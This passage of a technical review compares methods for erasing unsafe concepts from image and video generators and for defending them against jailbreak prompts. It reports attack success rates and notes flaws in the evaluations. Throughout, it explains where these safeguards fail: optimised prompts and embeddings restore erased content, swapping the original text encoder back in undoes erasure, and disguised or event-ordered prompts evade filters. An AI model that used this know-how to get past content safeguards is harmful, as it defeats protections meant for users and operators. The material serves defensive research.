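Zhang and colleagues borrowed the remedy from image classification, where extra training data had eased a similar conflict between accuracy and robustness. Their set $C$ contains 243 prompts of the form "a photo of" followed by the name of an object, and each iteration uses five. They took the names from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, and had a language model remove any prompt that might lead to the erased concept. Without this filter, the final method's ASR rises from 21.13% to 38.03%,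 presumably because a retained prompt related to the concept also protects part of the concept from erasure. With object names from another collection, ImageNet, the ASR was 45.07% even after filtering.

The weight $\gamma$ also has to balance the two aims. At 0.1, the ASR was 13.18% and the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, was 0.282. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.7 increased the CLIP score to 0.300 but also increased the ASR to 36.63%. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for nudity. They measured image quality on 10,000 captions from COCO, which also supplied the retained prompts, so quality may drop further on less familiar subjects.

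### Why the text encoder

ESD normally trains the denoiser. When AdvUnlearn also trained the denoiser, the term that protects image quality removed most of the robustness gained from the search for adversarial prompts. Training the text encoder instead gave a much better balance between robustness and image quality in tests on erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Part trained | Adversarial search | Protective term | ASR | FID |
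|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| Denoiser | No | No | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| Denoiser | Yes | No | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| Denoiser | Yes | Yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Text encoder | No | No | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Text encoder | Yes | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Zhang and colleagues had several reasons to try the encoder. It has fewer parameters than the denoiser, so it trains faster, and earlier work had found that the parts of a generator responsible for particular visual content are concentrated there. The encoder also processes every prompt before the denoiser, so changing it affects everything downstream. That explains both the low ASR and the very poor FID in the fifth row. Plain erasure applied to the text encoder damages the generator so much that it can hardly draw anything, including the prohibited content.

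The table doesn't include a text encoder trained with the protective term but without the search, so it is unclear how much of the fall in ASR from 73.24% to 21.13% comes from adversarial training and how much from moving the erasure to the encoder. Other tests suggest that the search contributes. When the search used one gradient step instead of 30, the ASR was 28.87%. Mixing the search vector into the concept's embedding, instead of placing it in front, raised the ASR to 45.07%.

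AdvUnlearn worked better on narrower concepts. Its ASR was 2% for the style of Van Gogh, compared with 36% for ESD, and 6% for churches, compared with 60%. Its FID was also better than ESD's in both cases. Training only the first layer of the encoder was enough for these concepts, but for nudity, robustness kept improving as more layers were trained. Nudity is probably harder because it can appear in many kinds of scene, which prompts can describe in different terms. Even after erasure, an attack that supplied an optimised embedding instead of text succeeded in 39.44% of attempts.

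A developer can also copy the trained encoder into another generator that uses the same original encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the generator used in training, this reduced the ASR from 95.74% to 16.20%. It helped much less in two generators that other people had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. The ASR was still 42.96% in Protogen and 61.27% in DreamShaper. The encoder's output was the same in each generator, so the differences must come from how each denoiser responds to it.

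The main drawback is training time. At 78.57 seconds per iteration, 1,000 iterations take nearly 22 hours on one professional graphics card. The version with a single search step takes 12.13 seconds per iteration, or about three and a half hours in total. Each run erases one concept from a small image generator, and for a video generator every search step would have to process a whole clip. After training, the generator runs at its normal speed, unlike one with a separate filter.

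Training the encoder may also be less convenient in newer systems. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a small encoder, but Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a full language model, which would take far more memory to train.

### Other ways to search

RECE, which Gong and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the gradient search with an exact calculation. The model's attention layers multiply the prompt's vectors by matrices to produce keys and values. RECE calculates which embedding would produce almost the same keys and values in the edited model as the concept did in the original. It then edits the matrices so that this embedding leads to harmless content, and repeats both steps. This takes seconds, but the calculation covers only these matrices, not how the rest of the denoiser uses the keys and values to make a picture.

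STEREO, from Srivatsan and colleagues (2025), separates the search for inputs that restore an erased concept from the final erasure. It first alternates between searching and erasing to collect a varied set of these inputs, each found after the earlier ones had stopped working. It then goes back to the original weights and erases the whole collection in one training run, using a harmless anchor concept to protect other content. The final model therefore doesn't accumulate the damage from many successive erasures.

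The AEGIS paper and *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) later compared these methods on prompts for nudity, using two white-box token searches, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D. The table gives the ASR. Some of the numbers in the second paper are copied from earlier publications.

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk, Li and colleagues | UnlearnDiffAtk, Yin and colleagues | P4D, Li and colleagues | P4D, Yin and colleagues |
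|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73% | 80% | 88% | 75% |
| RECE | 73% | 65% | 87% | 65% |
| STEREO | 14% | 31% | 46% | 30% |
| AdvUnlearn | 65% | 21% | 80% | 20% |

RECE does little better than ESD against these attacks, although it resisted Ring-A-Bell well, with an ASR of 13% in both papers. Ring-A-Bell is a search that doesn't use the erased model's gradients. STEREO is clearly more robust than RECE, but its figures differ between the papers by a factor of two in one column and by half in the other. The papers disagree widely about AdvUnlearn because Li and colleagues tested the version that trains the denoiser, while Yin and colleagues tested the version that trains the text encoder.

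### Is the target to blame?

AEGIS (Li et al., February 2026) argues that AdvUnlearn remains vulnerable to optimised prompts because it trains towards the wrong target. By its account, AdvUnlearn varies the input $c^{*}$ but keeps ESD's target, which depends on a single phrase, $c_e$. If that phrase lies at the edge of the concept, moving away from it may leave related meanings intact. The paper argues that a better target would come from the centre of the whole concept.

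AEGIS therefore replaces $c_e$ in the target with a learned vector $a$. It looks for the vector that minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid a)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c_e)\rVert^2+\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid a)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_e)\rVert^2$$

and updates $a$ by one gradient step per iteration. The input $c^{*}$ also gets one step, so AEGIS needs far less computation than AdvUnlearn with its 30.

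The second change concerns ordinary images. AEGIS has no retained prompts and instead tries to keep the weights close to their original values. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasing loss and $g_r = \theta-\theta_0$ the gradient of half the squared distance from the original weights. If a step that improves erasure would also increase this distance, the product $\langle g_e, g_r\rangle$ is negative, and AEGIS corrects the step to

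$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r .$$

With $\omega = 1$, the corrected step has no component that points away from the original weights. AEGIS starts with $\omega = 0$ so that the model can change freely at first, then raises $\omega$ during training.

With both changes, AEGIS reduced the ASR for nudity to 8.45% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 12.06% under P4D, with an FID of 17.43. Training took two hours, compared with one for ESD and 31 for AdvUnlearn on the same type of graphics card.

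Li and colleagues' ablation shows that the learned target vector matters. Removing it and keeping everything else raised the ASR from 8.45% to 52.11%, while FID barely changed. Replacing the distance penalty with retained prompts raised the ASR only to 9.93%. Adding the learned vector to plain ESD, with no adversarial input, reduced the ASR from 76.05% to 26.06%. This change alone was more effective than AdvUnlearn's whole search on the denoiser.

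It is much less certain that the vector works because it finds the centre of the concept. The sum it minimises is smallest when the prediction for $a$ lies halfway between the original and current predictions for $c_e$. The formula contains no related words, so nothing in it steers $a$ towards their common centre. The paper's main text places the vector close to the centre, but its appendix places it far away. Li and colleagues found that after training with this vector, the predictions for adversarial inputs were further from those for all five related words. This confirms that the erasure covers more of the concept, but it doesn't identify the reason. They could have tested the explanation directly by using the average of the predictions for the five words as the target.

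The comparison with AdvUnlearn is also less favourable to AEGIS than it looks. Li and colleagues consistently applied every method to the denoiser, but Zhang and colleagues had already rejected that version of AdvUnlearn. The next table shows the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk, using the recommended version of AdvUnlearn and adding S-GRACE, the method of Yin and colleagues. Each column comes from the method's own paper, except ESD's figures, which come from Zhang and colleagues.

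| Erased concept | ESD | AdvUnlearn, text encoder | AEGIS | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73% | 21% | 8% | 13% |
| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 2% | 12% | 0% |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Tench (a fish) | 48% | 4% | 6% | 2% |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 8% | 0% |

AEGIS is clearly better than AdvUnlearn only for nudity, where the rates correspond to 12 successful prompts out of 142, compared with 30 for AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn does as well or better on the other concepts, which have 50 test prompts each, but AEGIS trains much faster.

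Some of the image-quality figures also need checking. For nudity, Li and colleagues list the ASR of the denoiser version next to the FID and CLIP score of the text-encoder version. Their FID values for AEGIS on parachutes and tench are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had published for AdvUnlearn, which may be another mix-up.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AEGIS was considerably less robust, with an ASR for nudity of 26.76% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 35.92% under P4D. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model's different text encoder and training data make its concepts harder to separate. AEGIS was still much more robust than the denoiser version of AdvUnlearn, which had ASRs of 58.45% and 74.65%.

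### Is the search to blame?

Yin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the inner search. The search should minimise an average over many noise levels and noise samples, but calculating it at every step would take too long. By their account, AdvUnlearn uses one new random sample per step, and another method, R.A.C.E., uses the same sample throughout. They argue that with so few samples, the search finds inputs that only partly represent the concept, so the outer update erases only that part.

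To test this, they ran different searches for ten steps on models from which ESD had partly erased a concept. They then generated pictures from the resulting inputs and used CLIP scores, multiplied by 100, to measure how closely the pictures matched the concept. The average score was 26.22 with ten samples per step, 24.97 with one new sample per step, and 23.79 with a single sample reused throughout. More samples therefore produce better inputs, which supports the first half of the diagnosis.

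S-GRACE tries to get a better result from a single sample by adding a guidance term to the search:

$$\lVert n-\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c')\rVert^2+\lambda\,\big[1-\mathrm{sim}(\tau_0(c_e),\tau_0(c'))\big]$$

Here $n$ is the sampled noise, $\tau_0$ is the original text encoder, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity. The second term keeps the encoder's output for $c'$ close to its output for the concept.

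This raised the average score from 23.79 to 24.73, slightly below the 24.97 of the search attributed to AdvUnlearn. By Yin and colleagues' own measure, S-GRACE doesn't find better inputs than AdvUnlearn, so better inputs can't explain why S-GRACE's ASR is lower. Their imitation of AdvUnlearn's search is also only approximate, because the real search takes 30 steps and compares the prediction with the frozen model's prediction, not with the sampled noise.

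The guidance term nevertheless has a huge effect on the finished model. Without it, the ASR for nudity was 73.94%. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it was 12.68%, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it went back up to 37.32%. Yin and colleagues attribute both failures to poor search results, but the way S-GRACE erases the concept may be a better explanation. It trains the text encoder $\tau_\theta$, and for each input $c^{*}$ from the search it minimises

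$$\big[1+\mathrm{sim}(\tau_0(c_e),\tau_\theta(c^{*}))\big]+\alpha\,\big[1-\mathrm{sim}(\tau_0(c^{*}),\tau_\theta(c^{*}))\big]$$

along with a third term that preserves a set of harmless prompts. The first bracket pushes the new embedding of $c^{*}$ away from the concept. The second keeps it near its own old embedding, so that it ends up at something similar but harmless.

If the guidance is very strong, $c^{*}$ has nearly the same old embedding as $c_e$, so the two similarities can be treated as one number $s$, and the loss is $1+\alpha+(1-\alpha)s$. Yin and colleagues set $\alpha = 1.2$, so the loss is $2.2-0.2s$, which is smallest at $s = 1$, when the encoder hasn't changed. Without guidance, $c^{*}$ may have an embedding far from the concept's, and moving it further away does little to the concept itself. The guidance might therefore help mainly by producing inputs that suit this particular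 loss. Running the same erasure with each of the four searches would distinguish between the two explanations.

S-GRACE works well in practice, whatever the reason. It erases a concept in four minutes, partly because the outer update doesn't pass gradients through the denoiser. Its FID for nudity was 15.01, about the same as AdvUnlearn's 15.04 in the same test. The terms that protect other content are essential. When Yin and colleagues removed either the second bracket or the preserved prompts, the ASR fell to 0%, but FID rose to around 90. Attacks fail against a generator that can't produce a coherent picture, so the lower ASR doesn't indicate a better defence.

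Broad categories remain difficult to erase. After S-GRACE erased violence, UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded in 37.62% of attempts, compared with 79% for ESD. For illegal activity, the rates were 73.47% and 85%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the more complex meaning of these categories. Illegal activity has no common appearance, and whether a scene shows it may depend on context, so a single starting phrase gives an erasure method little information about what to remove. This is a serious limitation for a service whose policy covers such categories.

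### Erasure without a search

Developers can avoid the search by using methods without adversarial training, but most of the older ones fail against optimised prompts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the ASR for nudity was between 73% and 98% for four of these methods. SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the concept, was an exception at 11.27%, lower than AdvUnlearn. But it doubled the original model's FID to 33.62. Robustness is easy to get if image quality doesn't matter, so an erased model's ASR means little without a measure of image quality.

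*TEA* (Text Encoder Alignment; Farashah, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) trains the text encoder to make prompts that contain the concept being erased indistinguishable from prompts that don't. A language model first writes pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without. To erase churches, for example, it might pair "an old church by a lake" with "an old house by a lake". A small classifier, the discriminator, then learns to tell from each token's embedding whether it came from a prompt with the concept. The encoder learns to produce embeddings that the discriminator can't tell apart, while a preservation loss keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to the originals.

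TEA is adversarial in the sense that its encoder is trained against a discriminator, but unlike AdvUnlearn, it never searches for a prompt that restores the concept. It also doesn't use the denoiser in training, which explains how it can finish in a few seconds. Both kinds of prompt go through the current encoder at every step, because if the harmless embeddings stay fixed, the discriminator soon becomes too good to give the encoder a useful gradient.

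Farashah and colleagues justify the method with a bound. Let $R_c$ be the probability that a prompt with the concept produces the concept after training, and $R_h$ the same probability for a harmless prompt. Then

$$R_c \le R_h + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two kinds of embedding. It is the difference between the shares of the two kinds that this classifier labels as containing the concept. If harmless prompts produce the concept 1% of the time and the best classifier labels 15% of one kind and 5% of the other that way, $\Delta$ is 10 percentage points and $R_c$ is at most 11%.

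The bound explains why alignment should remove the concept, but it does not guarantee protection against jailbreaks. It applies to the average over a distribution of prompts, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. The attacker's optimised prompt may also look nothing like the prompts in the training pairs. TEA also trains against only one discriminator, so $\Delta$ could be larger than that discriminator's performance suggests.

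The evidence for robustness therefore has to come from tests. Farashah and colleagues report that, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA resists both black-box and white-box attacks better than the methods they compared it with, and preserves the quality of harmless pictures. They also report that it has the lowest attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5. This matters because nearly all the results for adversarial erasure come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or its close relatives. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a T5 text encoder and, like FLUX, processes text and image tokens together in a transformer. A method that changes only the text encoder doesn't depend on the details of the denoiser.

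If independent tests confirm these results, the compute-intensive inner search may be unnecessary for many concepts. AdvUnlearn's search would then be compensating for an erasure loss that covers only one phrase, while TEA covers more of the concept from the start by training on many different prompts. AEGIS improved with a new target and no search, which also suggests that the search may be unnecessary.

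### What remains in the denoiser

Methods that change only the text encoder leave the denoiser's weights untouched. *VisualErase* (October 2026) argues that cutting the connection between text and a concept leaves the generator's visual ability to draw that concept intact. The results for AdvUnlearn fit this argument. Its encoder protected well with one denoiser and poorly with another, and the attack with an optimised embedding still succeeded in 39% of attempts.

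The denoiser's remaining ability to generate the erased content may not matter much if a company runs the generator on its own servers and accepts only text, because users can reach the denoiser only through the trained encoder. It matters more if the service also accepts pictures or other inputs. If the weights are public, a user can undo the erasure without any training by replacing the trained encoder with the original.

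Erasing the concept from the denoiser prevents this simple reversal, but may not remove the model's ability to generate images of it either. ESD and AEGIS both train the denoiser's response to particular prompts or embeddings. Neither training loss requires the model to stop generating the concept from every other kind of input, and an ASR measured with text prompts can't show whether it has stopped.

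## What happens when a video model is adversarially trained, and what has been built instead?

AdvUnlearn and its successors all work on image generators. Liang and colleagues ran the main published trial on a video generator, comparing nine defences on CogVideoX, an open model. After adversarial training, none of the jailbreak prompts in their test succeeded, but the generator's harmless videos became much worse. Most defences since then change the prompt or steer the generator while it runs, without changing its weights.

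### Training a generator to show a warning

Liang and colleagues trained CogVideoX on 600 prompts, each paired with a target video. Half were harmless prompts paired with clips from OpenVid-1M, a public collection. The other half were toxic prompts paired with a warning clip, such as a screen with the text "This is an unsafe video". The researchers wanted the model to generate the warning for any toxic prompt.

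The adversarial part is a search that makes the toxic prompts harder. It replaces one word at a time with a term from a dictionary of more than 80 sensitive words, and looks for the replacement that reaches

$$\max_{\tilde x\in A(x')} L\big(G_\theta(\tilde x),\,v_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

where $A(x')$ is the set of one-word variants of the toxic prompt $x'$, $G_\theta$ is the generator and $v_{\text{safe}}$ the warning clip. The loss $L$ is large when the output is far from the warning. As in AdvUnlearn, an outer step then changes the weights to reduce this loss, along with the loss on the harmless pairs.

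A second copy of CogVideoX went through unlearning. It used the same prompts, but the toxic ones came with harmful clips $v'$ that CogVideoX had generated itself. With $x$ and $v$ as a harmless prompt and its clip, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,L\big(G_\theta(x),v\big)-\mathbb{E}\,L\big(G_\theta(x'),v'\big).$$

Because of the minus sign, the total falls as the generator's error on the harmful clips rises. Nothing in the formula limits that error, so training can keep lowering the total by damaging the generator further. ESD avoids this problem because it trains towards a fixed target.

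Liang and colleagues tested with 280 jailbreak prompts from T2VSafetyBench, 20 from each of 14 categories, and had GPT-4o judge the videos. They measured quality on 300 harmless prompts from MSVD, a collection of descriptions of short clips. Text–video similarity is the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the frames, and higher is better.

| Defence | ASR | Text–video similarity | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
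| None | 55.6% | 0.299 | 474.6 |
| Keyword list | 44.1% | 0.294 | 473.5 |
| Toxicity model | 54.5% | 0.289 | 48.5 (probably a misprint) |
| Breaking up sensitive words | 47.3% | 0.297 | 482.3 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.145 | 1268.0 |
| Unlearning | 0.1% | 0.157 | 1469.5 |
| SAFREE | 55.3% | 0.293 | 474.6 |
| Image classifier on ten frames | 54.9% | 0.290 | 485.2 |
| Classifier on a description of the clip | 53.9% | 0.296 | 476.1 |
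| Review by GPT-4o | 47.2% | 0.298 | 473.2 |

The keyword list did best apart from the two training methods, but it still let most of the successful attacks through. The toxicity model blocked almost nothing, probably because these prompts rarely sound abusive. The image classifier is a public detector of "not safe for work" pictures, so it is of little use against categories such as misinformation.

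The result for GPT-4o is hard to explain because GPT-4o was also used to decide which attacks had succeeded. As a defence, it examined one frame per second and blocked clips that it scored as unsafe. If it had scored each clip the same way both times, it should have blocked nearly every clip that later counted as a success, yet the attack success rate was still 47.2%. Either its scores changed a great deal between runs, or the two procedures differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

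The filters also score better in the quality columns. A filter doesn't change the generator, so any video that passes is as good as before. Ordinary users are worse off only when a filter blocks something harmless, and the comparison doesn't include this false positive rate.

### What the zero means

Adversarial training cut text–video similarity by half, so the trained model's videos had little to do with the harmless prompts that produced them. The generator may have learned to show the warning, or something like it, for almost any prompt. Its temporal consistency, which measures how smoothly one frame follows another, rose slightly from 0.966 to 0.975, as it would for a still screen. Liang and colleagues don't report how many harmless prompts led to the warning, so we can't tell whether the ASR of 0% comes from a generator that recognises toxic prompts or from one that has stopped following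 prompts altogether.

The training data made the second outcome likely. Half of the pairs had a warning as their target, and to offset them the generator had only 300 harmless clips, repeated over 100 rounds. None of the harmless prompts were chosen to resemble toxic ones, so any rough cue was enough to tell the two groups apart. The training also lacked an equivalent of AdvUnlearn's comparison with the original model.

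The paper is also unclear about which search the experiment used. The formula selects the replacement with the highest loss, and the supplement describes the same rule. The main text instead describes keeping a replacement if it lowers the loss, which would select the prompts that already come closest to producing the warning and are therefore the easiest to train on. The pseudo-code replaces a word without comparing losses. The main text probably contains a mistake, but only the code could show which search was used.

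Even the correct search makes prompts more explicit, because it takes every replacement word from a list of sensitive terms, whereas people who write jailbreak prompts usually remove such terms. The training set did contain disguised prompts, since most of the toxic ones came from T2VSafetyBench, but the search added no new disguises. There was also no control model trained on the same pairs without the search, so the adversarial part of the training may have contributed nothing to the fall in ASR.

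The test prompts may also overlap with the training prompts. Of the 300 toxic training prompts, 280 were a random sample from T2VSafetyBench, the source of all 280 test prompts, and neither the paper nor its supplement states that the two samples were separate. Two independent samples of 280 from a benchmark of about 5,000 prompts would share about 16, which is too few to explain the result. If the same 280 prompts were used for both training and testing, the test measured memorization of the training prompts. Even if the two sets have no prompts in common, they cover the same categories and styles of attack.

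Liang and colleagues ran one test on prompts from outside T2VSafetyBench, using 50 harmful descriptions from the video-safety dataset SafeWatch. Adversarial training reduced the ASR on CogVideoX from 47.8% to 5.0%, and unlearning reduced it to 0%. The effect therefore extended beyond T2VSafetyBench, but a generator that ignored its prompts would also have a very low ASR.

Adversarial training had a much smaller effect on Open-Sora, a second open generator, reducing the ASR from 52.9% to 34.3% and raising the FVD from 639.1 to 747.1. Unlearning did worse on both measures, with an ASR of 45.2% and an FVD of 919.4. Open-Sora kept more of its quality than CogVideoX but gained less safety, which fits the suspicion that much of CogVideoX's protection came from the damage to its video quality. Text–video similarity is uninformative here because the unmodified Open-Sora scored only 0.158, about the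 same as the damaged CogVideoX.

A fairer trial would take its training and test prompts from different sources. It would use many more harmless clips, or the original model's own predictions, and would include harmless prompts close to the boundary. It would also need a control model trained without the search, and a search for disguised prompts instead of more explicit ones. Saving the generator at several points during training would let researchers plot ASR against FVD, which might reveal a usable point between no defence and total breakdown. Researchers would also have to attack the trained model with full access to its new weights. The original run took about 12 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics card, so an ordinary research group could do several such runs.

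### Later attempts to retrain video models

No later study seems to have searched for adversarial prompts while training a video generator. Researchers have continued to work on concept erasure for video, though, and have run into the same conflict between safety and quality.

*T2VUnlearning* (2025) adapts ESD's approach to generators that predict a direction instead of noise. On HunyuanVideo, raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 7 cut the share of test results with nudity from 37.92% to 1.22%. The method also trains on varied wordings of each prompt, although it doesn't search for wordings that currently get past the erasure. Without this variety, erasure was much weaker on prompts that a language model had refined. Another part of the method limits the change to the unwanted content. Removing that part strengthened the erasure of nudity but degraded videos of other things.

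*FADE* (October 2026) trains a separate small module for each unwanted concept, and a router chooses which ones to apply. Another component varies the suppression from frame to frame, so that a brief unsafe moment doesn't affect the whole clip. *FADE* also tests a single module trained on all 16 unsafe collections at once. This module left less unsafe content in the frames, scoring 1.8 on the paper's measure against 4.2 for the full system, but its FVD rose to 729.1, which the paper describes as catastrophic forgetting. As with CogVideoX, the version that removed the most unsafe content also damaged the generator.

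*FADE* had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared on four collections of attack prompts. VideoEraser, which adjusts the prompt's embedding and guides the noise during generation, had the next lowest, at 1.3 to 1.7 times FADE's rate. None of the attacks targeted the router, which is a significant gap because a prompt that the router misclassifies may never reach the module meant to stop it.

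### T2VShield: rewriting the prompt and checking the clip

Liang and colleagues concluded from their comparison that a defence should leave the generator unchanged. Their system, T2VShield, rewrites the prompt before generation and checks the clip afterwards, so it also works with closed services.

T2VShield uses a multimodal language model to rewrite the prompt in steps. The model first describes what literally happens in the prompt, why somebody might have written it and what effect the scene should have. It then names the type of risk, lists the words responsible and decides how to remove, replace or generalise them. Finally, it checks the rewritten prompt, and T2VShield refuses the request if any risk remains.

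The language model also receives examples, because abstract safety instructions alone worked poorly. They come from a pool of 143 safe and 717 harmful video descriptions with their clips. T2VShield calculates the similarity between two samples $i$ and $j$ as

$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j)=0.7\cos(t_i,t_j)+0.3\cos(m_i,m_j)$$

where $t$ is the embedding of the description and $m$ the average embedding of four frames. It links samples with the same label if their similarity exceeds 0.7, and samples with different labels if it exceeds 0.3. For a new prompt, it retrieves the harmful samples with the most similar text, and gives a small bonus to those with links to other harmful samples. From each of these it follows the strongest link to a safe sample. The rewriter therefore gets a harmful scene together with a safe one that resembles it, which is more useful than an unrelated safe scene.

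The output check covers the whole clip, overlapping segments of about 15 frames, and segments of about five. In each segment, an image detector examines the frames, while a captioning model describes them and a text classifier labels the description. If either the detector or the text classifier raises a flag, the check blocks the video. Like denser frame sampling, the short segments catch more brief harmful moments but cause more false alarms. Liang and colleagues don't report how many harmless clips the check blocked.

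T2VShield reduced the ASR from 55.6% to 22.4% on CogVideoX and from 52.9% to 17.2% on Open-Sora. FVD on Open-Sora was 634.5, practically the same as without a defence. The examples seem to contribute most to the lower ASR. With LLaVA, a fairly small open model, plain rewriting left the ASR at 51.1%. The reasoning steps lowered it to 44.7%, the examples to 29.7%, and the output check to 22.4%. (The paper attributes these figures to Open-Sora, but the last one matches its result for CogVideoX.) The ASR also varied with the language model, from 33.6% with a Qwen model of 2 billion parameters to 17.8% with DeepSeek.

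T2VShield may also have been tested on prompts from its own example pool. Both the pool and the 50 prompts on which it reached an ASR of 12.3% with CogVideoX come from SafeWatch, so its rewriter may have had access to matching examples for some of those prompts. This possible overlap doesn't affect the results on T2VSafetyBench.

### TrajShield: predicting how the scene unfolds

T2VShield's rewriter checks the prompt for risky words and intentions, so it may miss a scene that turns violent only because of how the generator continues it. Zou and colleagues built TrajShield, published in May 2026, for this emergent risk. It works entirely on text and needs no training.

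A language model first splits the prompt into three parts. One describes everything that stays the same during the clip, such as the people, the setting and the camera style. Another is a short statement of what the user wants to depict. The last is the action, which the model writes as a beginning, middle and end, filling in any details the prompt omits.

The language model then gives each state $k$ three risk scores between 0 and 1. The content score $r_k^{(c)}$ rates the state on its own, the transition score $r_k^{(t)}$ rates the change from the state before, and the prospective score $r_k^{(p)}$ rates where the scene is heading. TrajShield takes the highest of the three and looks for the first state above a threshold $\tau$:

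$$r_k=\max\big(r_k^{(c)},\,r_k^{(t)},\,r_k^{(p)}\big),\qquad t_r=\min\{k : r_k>\tau\}$$

If no state exceeds the threshold, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged. Otherwise, TrajShield keeps the description of the people and setting word for word, keeps the action before $t_r$, and replaces the action from $t_r$ onwards.

Suppose a prompt describes two drivers who quarrel after a minor collision. The model might predict that they shout, then one pushes the other, then they fight. If these states score 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the push is the first risky state. The new prompt would keep the quarrel but specify that the drivers never touch each other. This stays closer to the user's idea than a peaceful scene would.

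The prospective score makes the outcome sensitive to the threshold. If the model had judged a fight more likely from the start of the quarrel and scored the first state at 0.6, $t_r$ would be the beginning of the clip, and TrajShield would have no earlier action to preserve, even though the opening was harmless. Looking further ahead catches more risks, but it also gives the rewriter more of the scene to change.

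Zou and colleagues tested TrajShield on six commercial video models with 700 prompts, 50 from each of 14 categories. TrajShield reduced the mean attack success rate from 70.2% to 17.8%. They compared it with other prompt defences on three of the models.

| Model | No defence | Keyword list | Toxicity model | Plain rewriting | TrajShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixVerse 5.5 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 45.9% | 31.3% | 15.6% |
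| Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 58.7% | 34.6% | 42.2% | 16.0% |
| Sora 2 | 90.7% | 82.4% | 68.3% | 51.6% | 20.9% |

These prompts were undisguised, which probably explains why the toxicity model did so much better here than on CogVideoX. In a separate test with several kinds of jailbreak prompt, the most effective attacks exploited the order of events, and one reached an ASR of 95.1% on Sora 2. TrajShield reduced the ASR to between about 6% and 21% for every combination of attack and model, but the attacks weren't designed against it. T2VShield is missing from the comparison, although Zou and colleagues describe it as the only other comprehensive defence for video generators.

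TrajShield hardly changed the quality of harmless videos. On Veo 3.1, text–video similarity fell from 0.717 to 0.701, and on Sora 2 it stayed the same. But the harmless prompts again came from MSVD and described everyday activities, most of which need no intervention. A harder test would use tense scenes that end peacefully, such as a heated debate or a boxing weigh-in, and count how often TrajShield changes them unnecessarily.

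TrajShield's main claim, that it prevents harm the prompt doesn't mention, also hasn't been tested directly. TrajShield reduced the mean ASR from 66.6% to 14.3% across T2VSafetyBench's three categories of temporal risk, but the prompts in those categories were written to produce unsafe sequences. The method was built for innocent prompts that have unexpected results. Testing this emergent risk would require ordinary prompts that a generator has been observed to turn into unsafe videos.

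One result suggests that TrajShield's prediction step can make attacks more successful if its output isn't rewritten. When Zou and colleagues removed the final rewriting step and repeated the test on Kling 2.1, the ASR for sequences of actions was 64%, compared with 12% for the full system and 28% with no defence. In another temporal category, the ASR was 72% without the rewriting step, compared with 42% with no defence. Zou and colleagues don't comment on these increases over the undefended model. A plausible explanation is that the language model writes out the harmful continuation that the original prompt left vague, and this text then reaches the generator unchanged. If the rewriting step fails, an operator should therefore refuse the request or use the original prompt.

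TrajShield depends less on its language model than T2VShield does. With five models, all of them large, the average ASR on Kling stayed between 16.4% and 19.9%, although the rates for single categories varied more (from 16% to 42% for gore). The reported results don't include running times, but every prompt needs at least one analysis by a large language model, and a risky prompt also needs a rewrite.

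### SafeCA: regulating attention during generation

Both rewriting systems treat the generator as a black box. An operator with access to its internal layers can change how the prompt influences generation, without retraining the model. *Pulling The REINS* (2026) does this by steering a video model's internal representations. SafeCA (August 2026) acts on the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt's keys and values reach the video.

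For *SafeCA*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) first compared the attention features of 128 jailbreak prompts with those of 128 harmless ones, in 28 layers and at 20 denoising steps. The difference between the two groups grew as denoising went on and was largest in the deeper layers. SafeCA therefore intervenes during the first 60 steps, before the difference has built up, and only in the 16 layers where it is greatest.

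To prepare, the operator runs harmless prompts through the generator and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the attention features at each chosen step and layer. About 64 prompts are enough. During generation, SafeCA compares each prompt token's attention value $a$ with this record and multiplies the token's key and value by a factor between 0 and 1. Two parts do most of the work:

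$$g_1=\exp\!\Big(-0.7\,\Big[\frac{a-\mu}{s}-\tau\Big]_+\Big),\qquad g_2=\frac{\mathrm{clip}(a,\;\mu-0.2s,\;\mu+0.2s)}{a}$$

The first factor weakens tokens whose attention is unusually high. The bracket $[\cdot]_+$ is zero below the threshold $\tau$, so this factor leaves ordinary tokens unchanged. The second factor limits every token's attention to a narrow band around the mean. For example, if $\mu=1$, $s=0.5$ and $\tau=1.5$, a token with $a=2$ lies two standard deviations above the mean. Then $g_1=e^{-0.35}\approx 0.70$ and $g_2=1.1/2=0.55$, and SafeCA reduces the token's key and value to about 39% of their strength. A third factor weakens them slightly more if the overall attention pattern is far from the harmless patterns.

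The second factor must also affect many harmless tokens. If attention values on harmless prompts follow a bell curve, SafeCA scales down about 42% of them, because that share is more than 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. The method also measures how unusual a prompt is rather than whether it is harmful, so a harmless prompt unlike the reference prompts could trigger it too.

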